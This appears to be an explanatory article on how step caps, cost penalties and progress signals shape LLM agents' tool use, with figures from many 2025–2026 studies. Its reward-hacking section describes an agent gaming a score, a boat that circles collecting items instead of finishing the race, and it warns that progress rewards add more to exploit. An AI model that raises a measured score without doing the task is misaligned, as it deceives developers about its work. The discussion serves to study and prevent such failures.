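# Step budgets and cost penalties for LLM agents, and why progress signals can be gamed

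## What is an agent's step, and what does it cost?

In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM), which is a program that generates text, works on a task by using tools. It can search the web, read files, run commands or edit code, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Developers use agents for programming and research, where a single request may lead to dozens of actions. Every action takes time and costs money, and the basic design doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop when further work no longer helps. Developers therefore limit how long agents run, penalize them for actions during training, or score their progress along the way. Some of these methods cut off work that would have succeeded, and others teach an agent to earn a good score without doing the task.

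An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that sends it instructions, executes the tools and enforces any limits. Together they run the agent loop. In each pass through the loop, called a step, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request and a list of available tools (a model call), and the model replies with a request to run the test suite (a tool call). The harness runs the tests and sends back the output, which shows three failures (the observation). In the second step, the model reads the code and its tests. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth step has no tool call, only the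 final answer, a sentence saying the bug is fixed.

The loop ends because the model's last reply contains no tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same stopping rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rule makes no reference to whether the tests pass. A model that announces success too early ends the run, and a model that keeps asking for tools keeps the run going, through hundreds of calls if need be. Anthropic warns that a loop without limits can run long on open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase". (The vocabulary varies between companies. Anthropic's word for a step is "turn", while Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer.)

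### Why the cost compounds

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the instructions, earlier tool calls and all observations so far at every step. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, for both the text sent to the model (input) and the text it generates (output). If an agent opens a 2,000-token file in step 2 of a 40-step run, the harness sends that file to the model 38 times, once in each remaining step.

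Suppose the first call contains 1,000 tokens and each further step adds 1,000. The model processes 1,000 tokens in step 1, 2,000 in step 2 and 10,000 in step 10, for a total of 55,000 over ten steps. The total for *n* steps is 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so a 40-step run processes 820,000 tokens, about fifteen times as many as a ten-step run. The last ten of those 40 steps account for 355,000 tokens, more than six times the first ten, so a useless step late in a run uses far more tokens than an early one.

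*Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The average run took 40 steps and produced a record of 48,400 tokens, including 30,400 tokens of tool results. Because the model rereads the record at each step, it used about 1.0 million tokens per bug in total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's coding task on the same benchmark used on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem about code, mostly because of input tokens.

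Providers reduce the cost of repeated input with prompt caching. They store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits agent loops, since each prompt is the previous one with text added at the end. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed cached input at a tenth of the normal input price for most Claude models and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, with a 25% surcharge for writing new text to the cache.

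At the one-tenth rate, the 40-step run above costs as much as 128,000 ordinary input tokens instead of 820,000, and the ten-step run costs as much as 17,000 instead of 55,000. Four times the steps therefore still costs 7.5 times as much. At the one-fortieth rate, the multiple falls to about five. Caching lowers the price of rereading each token, but the number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin points out that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, even though the data the harness sends grows quadratically.

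*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) found that caching cut the cost of running web-research agents by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Re-reading still accounts for most of the remaining cost. When Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding tasks, cached input was the largest item in every phase, even though Anthropic charges fifty times as much for an output token from that model as for a cached one.

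Shortening the history can also save money. Many harnesses summarise older messages once the context, meaning all the text the model receives in a call, nears its maximum size. This limits the largest single prompt but not the total over a run, a distinction that *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) makes. Removing text can also add steps. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which deleting 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again. Xiao and colleagues trimmed more selectively, using a cheaper model to remove useless, repeated and outdated passages as the agent worked, which cut total cost by 21% to 36% with no loss of performance. Still, the number of steps affects cost more than the length of the history does, and most of the methods below try to reduce it.

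### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the agent attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the choices that led to high scores become more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is given once, at the end of the rollout, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

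A reward of 1 carries little information on its own, because nearly every rollout gets it on an easy task, while only one in fifty may get it on a hard one. The training method therefore needs an expected reward to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a substitute that takes less compute. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each with the rest, so the group supplies the expected reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO and its variants have become the default for training language models.

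The comparison takes two operations. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If one of three rollouts of the auth.ts task fixes the tests and the other two do not, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.33 and their standard deviation is 0.47, so the successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.33) ÷ 0.47 = +1.41 and each failed one has −0.71. Training then makes the successful rollout's choices more likely and the others' less likely. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the successful agent read the same file three times before finding the bug, training makes the repeated reading more likely along with the fix.

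If all three rollouts succeed, one in four steps and another in 40, the rewards are all 1 and their spread is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, including that four steps were enough. Groups with zero spread are common. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

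A small penalty for extra steps breaks the tie, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the difference. If the three successes receive rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, the standard deviation is only 0.008, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. A difference of 0.02 in reward now affects the model's update about as much as the difference between success and failure did in the first group. Some variants avoid this. Dr. GRPO, for example, skips the division, so the same three rollouts would have advantages of +0.01, 0 and −0.01. The effect of a cost penalty therefore depends on the training method as well as on the size of the penalty.

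### Four devices that are easy to confuse

People use "budget" or "limit" loosely for several different things. They act at different times and fail in different ways.

| Device | When it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | While the agent runs | The harness ends the run at a fixed number of steps, calls, tokens, minutes or dollars |
| Budget shown to the agent | While the agent runs | The model sees how much it may use and has to pace itself |
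| Cost penalty | During training | The reward shrinks as the rollout uses more calls or steps |
| Progress signal | During training, during a run, or both | A score before the end estimates how much of the task is done |

A cap applies regardless of what the model does. Anthropic's harness accepts a maximum number of steps and a maximum spend in dollars. With a limit of two steps, the auth.ts run would have stopped before the edit, and the user would have received an error code instead of a final answer. Spending can still exceed the dollar limit, because the harness can count the cost of a reply only once it arrives. The excess can be the cost of one reply, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

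A model may overrun a budget that is only shown to it. The feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* puts a running countdown of tokens in the context so that the model can wrap up its work before the budget runs out. Anthropic describes these budgets as "advisory, not enforced" and recommends a separate hard limit for anyone who needs one. The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text only once, when it first appears, however often the model rereads it. In the 40-step example, the countdown would fall by about 40,000 tokens while the model read 820,000.

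Training with a cost penalty changes a model's weights so that it tends to make fewer calls, but it doesn't add a counter or limit that a user can see. The penalty may save money on every later run, but it cannot guarantee that any particular run will be short, so developers who need that guarantee still need a cap.

Progress signals exist because outcome rewards come late. After a 40-step failure, a single 0 does not show which step went wrong. For the auth.ts task, a simple progress signal would be the share of the three originally failing tests that now pass. *DeepSeekMath* tried a more detailed signal for mathematics, in which a separate model scored each reasoning step and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward.

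Rewarding an agent for progress is different from showing it a progress score. The training program uses a progress reward to update the model's weights, which changes its behaviour on later tasks even if the model never sees the number. A displayed score is text in the model's context, so it may influence the next step of that run but does not change the weights. A developer can do either or both. With both, the model learns to raise a number that it can also see.

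### Reward hacking

Rewards stand in for what a developer wants, but the two can differ. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues give a classic example from a boat-racing video game. The agent earned rewards for collecting items along the course as well as for winning. It circled a small area and collected the same items repeatedly instead of finishing, which earned a high score but lost the race.

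The boat learned to cheat because training strengthens whatever earns reward, and circling earned more than racing. Cost penalties and progress rewards both add components to the reward. According to the same survey, each added component gives the model one more thing to exploit, and a single reward at the end is harder to hack because it leaves less to exploit.

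## Why do agents keep working after it stops helping?

An agent should take another step only if the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks, which include the tokens and time used and any risk of damaging work that is already right. The expected gain is the increase in the chance of a correct result, multiplied by the value of that result.

Suppose an agent has finished a piece of work that has a 0.2 chance of containing an error, and each check halves that chance. The first check lowers the chance by 0.1, and the next three lower it by 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. If a correct result earns 1 point and each check deducts 0.02 points, the agent should stop after the third check, because the fourth would gain less than the penalty. Without a penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop, because the gain never reaches zero.

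Without a penalty for checking, there is no limit on how many checks the agent should make, but even a very small penalty sets one. At 0.001 per check, the agent should stop after seven checks, only four more than at the earlier penalty of 0.02.

### Where the rule comes from

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a stopping rule in 1991 as part of rational metareasoning, the theory of how much a program should think before it acts. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for the computing used. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the program should stop and act once no available computation has a positive value.

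The calculation has to cover more than one step. A web search may be worth nothing until the agent opens one of the pages it found, so an agent that judged each step by its immediate gain might never search. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and researchers have often used the immediate gain as an approximation.

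Hansen and Zilberstein studied the same decision for anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever someone interrupts them and improve it if they get more time. Their paper, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), gives a method for deciding when such a system should stop improving its answer and act on it. The method uses a performance profile, a record made in advance of how quality tends to rise with computing time. It also determines when to pause and measure the current quality, since measuring takes time too.

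An LLM agent usually has neither a profile for the task nor a reliable measure of how good its current answer is. Its steps can also do harm. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies Russell and Wefald's view to agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that a tool call may change the environment as well as return information.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Even an agent with a bounded goal, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, may go on counting and inspecting them because it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. The argument assumes that the agent maximises its chance of success and puts no value on the resources it uses, as in the zero-cost case from the example above. Today's agents normally stop by themselves, so the practical question is how late they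 stop.

### How many calls are redundant?

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search and file reading. It counted a tool call as removable if the agent could have skipped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, and still had the evidence for its answer. At least one call was removable in 183 runs (82.8%), and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2% of its runs, compared with 85.7% for the smaller model. The paper attributes the problem more to how developers train agents than to the competence of any one model, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that.

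They found three forms of waste, and a run could contain more than one:

| Form | What the agent does | Share of the 183 runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | Confirms a fact again, follows an irrelevant lead, or splits one lookup into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats | Makes nearly the same call and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Missed evidence | Comes across a useful clue, ignores it and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

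The most common form, confirming a fact twice, does the least harm because the agent has found the fact and can still answer correctly after the extra call. Repeats often turn into a loop that lasts until the harness ends the run, leaving the agent with no answer. Missing limits in the harness's own code can also cause endless loops. With missed evidence, the agent never obtains what it needs. In one run, six different searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the relevant yearly figures, but the agent never opened it. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it reached the cap without answering.

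But the error rates don't prove that repeats or missed clues cause wrong answers. Hard questions are likely to produce more failed searches and more wrong answers, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

The labels are also uncertain, because another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, assigned them. Ye and colleagues compared this judge with a fixed text-matching rule on a larger set of 7,964 calls. The rule flagged 1,307 calls as near-duplicates, and the judge had marked 99.8% of them as removable. This is good evidence that the judge recognises repeats, which are the easiest removable calls to spot, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell an unnecessary confirmation from a prudent one.

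Hindsight makes that distinction harder to draw. For the larger set, the judge saw the whole run and the correct answer. A search that confirms an earlier result looks unnecessary to a judge who knows the result was right, but the agent didn't know that when it searched. The 68.0% figure is best read as the share of calls that turned out to be unnecessary. The agents could probably have recognised only some of those calls as useless at the time.

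### Coding agents after the bug is fixed

Coding tasks allow a firmer measurement, because tests can show when the work was finished. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's patch (its changes to the code) after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. The agents never saw these tests or their results. In the main experiments on two open models and two benchmarks, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct patch.

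The worst case was Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which typically had a correct patch at step 38 and then worked for another 57 steps. Recent commercial models also kept working after they had a correct patch, but their runs were shorter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna typically had a correct patch by step 9, after which Haiku continued for 10 more steps and Luna for 6.

In the settings where Cim and colleagues classified the extra steps, 48% to 63% were verification, such as running tests or writing new ones, and another 15% to 29% were reading files and searching the code. The extra steps are also the most expensive because they come late in the run. But the agents had some reason to take them, since without access to the official tests they had to find their own evidence that the patch worked.

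### Why training doesn't teach agents to stop

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the stopping rule as a condition for calling a tool at all:

(chance of a correct answer with the tool − chance without it) × reward for a correct answer > extra cost of the call

An outcome reward doesn't penalize any call, even one that does nothing, so a call is worth making if it raises the chance of success by just one in ten thousand. Under GRPO, useless calls in successful rollouts can even become more frequent.

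Zeng and colleagues observed this while training models to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Under an outcome reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. To test whether the reward was responsible, they continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. Calls fell to 2.8, and accuracy on three benchmarks was about one point lower than with the outcome reward alone. This is fairly direct evidence that the reward caused the extra calls, at least for mathematics with a single tool.

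Some of the extra calls models make after training are useful, since models also learn to use tools well. In *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0.62 to 1.13 calls per mathematics problem, and accuracy rose from 37.0% to 51.7%. But models also waste calls on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.2% without tools before training, and 90.8% with 1.08 calls per problem afterward.

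Chen and colleagues suggest that training doesn't correct this because a model that uses tools by default produces very few rollouts without them. If every rollout in a group calls a tool, GRPO's comparison can't show that the model could have answered without one.

Some developers go further and reward tool calls directly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for each tool call, up to a limit. They also report that agents making fewer, more deliberate calls did better than agents making frequent ones.

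### A tendency to call tools by default

Reinforcement learning may strengthen a tendency to make unnecessary tool calls that models already have, rather than create it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six small models from three families on When2Call, a benchmark where the right response is sometimes not to call a tool. The models did well when a call was necessary and much worse when it wasn't, with overall accuracy between 55% and 70%. For example, when a user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device, the model should ask for the missing details, but it calls the tool anyway.

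Shi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They identified one set of internal features whose activity correlates with calling a tool and another whose activity correlates with not calling one. When the two sets were equally active, all six models were still more likely to call a tool. They were equally likely to call or not only when the features for not calling were more active. Adjusting the activity to cancel this bias raised accuracy on the cases that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, with little loss on the other cases.

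Ye and colleagues cite this result as evidence of a bias that precedes agent training. The experiment can't fully establish that, because developers had already trained at least the Gemma and Ministral models to follow instructions, and that training may have included tool use.

Larger models also call tools on tasks that don't need them. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task.

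Agents may keep working because their models misestimate which questions they can answer without tools. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools to measure how reliably they got it right. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it had answered correctly more than 90% of the time without them. Across all the questions, the number of calls was not consistently related to how well the model did without tools.

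### When more work makes the result worse

The halving example assumed that a check can only remove errors. If the agent also revises its work, it can break something that was right. Whether another revision helps then depends on two rates: the share of wrong answers that it corrects and the share of correct answers that it spoils. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards a fixed limit:

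limit = correction rate ÷ (correction rate + spoiling rate)

Suppose each revision corrects half of the wrong answers, as before, but also makes 5% of the correct ones wrong. Accuracy then approaches a limit of 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 91%. An agent that starts at 80% accuracy rises to 86%, then 88.7%, then 89.9%. With a cost of 0.02 per revision, it should now stop after two revisions instead of three. An agent that starts at 95% is already above the limit, and one revision lowers it to 92.8%.

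Better agents therefore have less to gain from revising and more to lose. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the break-even point. At 75% accuracy, revising helps on average only if the correction rate is more than three times the spoiling rate. At 95%, it has to be more than nineteen times as high.

Experiments find both gains and losses from revision. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers once, without any new information. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 model-benchmark combinations. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers and changed 159 from right to wrong. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which began with 17% accuracy on GSM8K, corrected 381 answers and changed 44 from right to wrong. Zhang also found that more forceful instructions to change the answer increased harmful changes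 more than helpful ones.

In *GIER* (2025), most of the improvement came in the first three of five revision rounds, after which the gains stopped or partly reversed. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that fix a mistake in the first round and introduce a different one in the third. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell gradually as it refined its own answers, because errors in its earlier attempts influenced the later ones. Sampling separate answers and taking a majority vote improved accuracy steadily, so extra computation helped when the model didn't build on its own drafts.

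Code can get worse in ways a user may not notice. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) had models revise programs ten times. When the prompts asked for better security, 27% of the revisions improved it, mostly in the first three rounds. Later rounds added new and subtler vulnerabilities. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) tested GPT-4o in 96 series of revisions and found a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts asked for more secure code.

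Extra information can also do damage. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model also received material that another model had written about the task, it broke 100.

Most of these experiments used older or smaller models, and many gave the model nothing new to work with. An agent that runs tests between revisions has better evidence, but it can still lose a correct solution. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 914 failed runs in which a coding agent found the right part of the code but submitted a wrong patch. In 97 of them, the agent had made an edit that closely resembled the reference solution, then overwrote or damaged it. A similar edit may not have worked, but in five runs the earlier patch was identical to the reference, and all five passed the tests when resubmitted. Cim and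 colleagues tested every version and found that 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one.

### When more work helps

Those losses are small compared with what agents gain by continuing. The results from Cim and colleagues allow a comparison between the agent's first edit and its final patch, among runs that had a correct patch at some point:

| Model and benchmark | Correct after the first edit | Correct at the end |
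|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 66% | 92% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 95% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 48% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 80% | 96% |
| Seed-OSS, SWE-bench Pro | 38% | 96% |

An agent that always submitted its first edit would have lost between 16 and 58 percentage points of these successes. The loss is largest on SWE-bench Pro, which has the hardest tasks, but Seed-OSS solved few of them, so its figures come from a small sample. Stopping at the first correct patch would beat both policies, but identifying that patch requires the official tests.

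In one run described in *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent was repairing the scoring in Hextris, a browser game with falling blocks. It edited the code, replayed the game and saw the same wrong score of 9 as before. After more inspection and several reloads, a replay reached 27, and the final patch passed a separate set of tests. If the agent had stopped after its first edit instead of checking it, it would have submitted a fix that didn't work.

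Repeated revision helps some models for longer than others. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model were still correcting more of their errors in the third round, while a DeepSeek model gained almost nothing after the first. The paper's explanation is that weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which they can catch by rechecking, while stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes in how they set up the problem.

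Agents also sometimes make too few tool calls. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often used no tools on questions they could almost never answer alone. Tools helped most on slightly easier questions, such as those Qwen3-8B could answer alone 20% to 40% of the time. Across six commercial and open frontier models, access to tools raised average accuracy on hard GSM8K problems from 16% to 46% and lowered it on easy ones from 93% to 86%. Part of both changes may be a statistical artefact, because Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by the models' scores without tools, and unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average on a second attempt.

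Telling a model to use fewer tools cuts useful calls along with useless ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested prompts that discouraged tool use, which reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks. Accuracy fell more per call avoided on the hard tasks, where the models needed the tools.

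## What do hard caps stop, and what do they miss?

The harness enforces a hard cap, whereas an instruction to use fewer tools leaves the decision to the model. But no matter what the harness counts, a cap misses some kinds of waste.

| Cap on | What the harness counts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Passes through the agent loop | A single step can use thousands of tokens |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Tools can have costs of their own |
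| Time | Minutes since the run or a tool call began | Agents working in parallel can spend a lot in a minute |
| Money | Charges so far | The exact cost of a reply is known only after it arrives |
| Retries | Attempts at a call that fails | Calls that succeed but achieve nothing don't count |
| Depth | Levels of agents that start other agents | One agent can start many others at the same level |

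A limit written only in the prompt is even weaker when an agent reads text an attacker has planted, so AWS's *Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops* recommends enforcing limits in the gateway that carries the agent's traffic.

### Framework defaults

LangGraph is a framework in which developers build an agent as a graph of nodes, which are pieces of code such as "call the model" or "run the tools". Its "recursion limit" caps the length of a run, not its depth, by counting super-steps, which are rounds in which one or more nodes run. The default limit is 25, according to the documentation for the JavaScript version. If one node calls the model and another runs the tools, each pass through the agent loop takes two super-steps, so the default allows twelve rounds of tool calls and a final answer.

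The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts turns, each with one model call. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0, gives a default limit of ten turns. Other tools leave the number to the developer. LiteLLM is a proxy that passes model calls on to providers, and its *Agent Iteration Budgets* uses 25 calls and $5 per session as an example. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* shows a limit of 30 seconds and three attempts for each task within a run.

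These numbers are low for some work. The coding agents in the first section averaged 40 steps per bug, which neither default would allow. LangChain tells developers that reaching the limit unexpectedly probably means the graph contains an endless cycle, but that complex graphs can also reach it in normal use. The counter can't distinguish the two cases. (How much success a given cap costs is the subject of a later section.)

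### What happens at the limit

By default, both LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK stop with an error at the cap, which can lose useful work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the LangChain user nirgi reported that the calling program never received the partial result once the error occurred. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent that had apparently completed some work, but the user couldn't retrieve even the last tool result.

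Both frameworks let developers avoid ending a run with this error. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps, which the developer's code can check in order to return the work so far before the error occurs. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how to replace the error with a final message. In its example, the message says that the agent couldn't finish and asks the user to narrow the request. This message is easier to handle than an error, but the user still gets none of the work unless the developer's code adds it.

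A harness can also let a person decide whether a halted run should continue. TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft, blocks all further model calls in a halted run until a human operator resumes it.

Whichever method the developer chooses, other programs need a record of why the run ended. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends five named outcomes: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An exhausted budget should never count as success, because a program that receives a tidy final message may then treat half-finished work as complete.

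### Loops without an effective limit

Developers sometimes leave out the cap or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published code for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which a program can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective stopping condition. Such a loop may well end in practice, but the code doesn't guarantee it.

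They found an example in bisheng, an open-source platform for LLM applications. Its code for calling models from the company Moonshot works like this:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads the reply's "finish reason", a label that shows whether the model has finished or wants a tool.
3. If the model asked for a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
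4. If the finish reason is "tool_calls", the program goes back to the first step.

The loop normally ends only when the model stops requesting tools. If the model keeps requesting searches, the loop continues, and every round makes the conversation longer and the next call more expensive. The code has a "break" statement that runs when the model requests a different tool, but it ends only the inner loop over the tool requests in one reply. The outer loop then sends the model the same conversation again.

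To find such cases, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a static analyser, which examines code without running it. IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common list of facts, such as loops, model calls, additions to the conversation, limits and exits. It covers eight frameworks, and the translation has to account for how each one behaves. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop by connecting the tool node back to the model node, so the code may contain no ordinary loop command.

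It then joins the facts into a graph of which parts of the program can lead to which others, and looks for cycles. A cycle that an agent can reach becomes a candidate if it triggers agent actions, contains something costly or makes the stored conversation grow. Finally, IAL-Scan checks whether an effective limit covers the cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output, like the one in bisheng, doesn't count as an effective limit.

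The team ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories of agent applications, each with at least one GitHub star. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 filtered down to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 repositories, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the code did have limits, but in places that were hard to find, such as a framework's default setting.

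The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and agent conversations with no turn limit (14). Codex, given the same search, found only 50 of the 68 and used about 34 times as many tokens per project.

The 47 repositories are 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. A review of the extra alerts from Codex and a simpler LLM search found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, and all three may have missed others. The LLM filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same candidates. The researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, so the result counts missing safeguards, not agents that actually ran out of control.

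### Why an existing limit can fail

A limit works only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. Suppose an agent may take ten turns to write an answer, and a second model then accepts the answer or sends it back for another try. Each attempt starts a new count. After 30 rejections, the agent can have made 300 model calls, although no attempt exceeded its limit. The developer also needs to cap the number of attempts, or set a single cap on the total turns across all attempts.

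IAL-Scan checks for this. When Hou and colleagues removed the check, the tool found 60 of the confirmed failures instead of 68, and its false alarms rose from six to ten.

Error handling can create the same problem. LiteRAG, one of the affected projects, repeatedly requests a plan from a model until it gets one it can read and accept, with no limit on the number of requests. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds an instruction to "respond with a real output" and calls the model again, so repeated failures also make the prompt longer.

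Static analysis can't detect when an agent with a proper cap wastes its steps. A research agent with a limit of 100 steps might find the answer at step 12 in one run, but in another keep searching for a nonexistent document until it reaches the cap. The code is identical in both runs, and only the search results differ. Hou and colleagues exclude this kind of failure from their study for that reason. A harness has to examine the calls and results while the agent runs to catch the failure before the cap does.

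### Detecting a stalled agent

The simplest stall detector looks for repeated tool calls. The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) converts each call's tool name and arguments into a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of the 20 most recent calls. Its developers added this after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. The detector catches such a loop within three repetitions, long before a step cap would.

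Other detectors also examine results. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent OpenHands counts as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *AgentLoop* (2026) compares what successive calls return and measures how similar the calls are, so they don't have to match exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) adds a check for whether the task's state has stayed the same for a set number of steps. A harness could also check for edits that keep getting smaller, although a one-character edit may fix the bug.

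Waiting for a slow job can cause a false alarm. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute build and checks its status every 30 seconds with the same call. A detector that compares only calls may stop the agent at the third check. One that also compares results would let it continue if the status changes from "40% complete" to "45% complete". But if the status tool returns only "running" each time, OpenHands's rule would flag the agent at the fourth check. A tool that waits for the build and replies once would avoid the problem. A detector that compares results can also miss a real loop if the output includes a timestamp, because every result then looks new.

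A detector of exact repeats can also miss loops when the agent rewords its searches. An agent looking for a town's population in 2019 might search for "population 2019", then "number of inhabitants 2019", then "2019 census residents". These searches have different hashes, so the detector doesn't flag them even if they all fail in the same way. The agent that never opened the World Bank table, for example, had come across it in six different searches. Measuring similarity may catch some of these cases, but "population 2018" is closer in wording to "population 2019" than either rewording is, and it asks for a different fact. Loosening the match to catch more loops will therefore stop some useful searches.

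### After an alarm

Once a detector fires, the harness can end the run, block the repeated call or send the model a message. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that uses open models to process DNA sequencing data, sends a message telling the model to stop and summarise its results. It sent this message 14 times. The loop ended in 12 cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached the cap.

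Blocking had much less effect when Chen, Singh and colleagues tested it on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls. Their blocker refused exact repeats and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Its success rate (25.3% and 25.1%) and number of steps (14.7 and 15.0) hardly changed. The blocker avoids running the tool again, but the developer still pays for the model call that proposed the repeat.

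The difference may come from whether the task was already complete. RADAgent's models tended to repeat a call because they didn't recognise that they had finished, so an instruction to summarise was enough. The CodeGym agent still had to solve the task, and a refusal gave it no information about how to do so.

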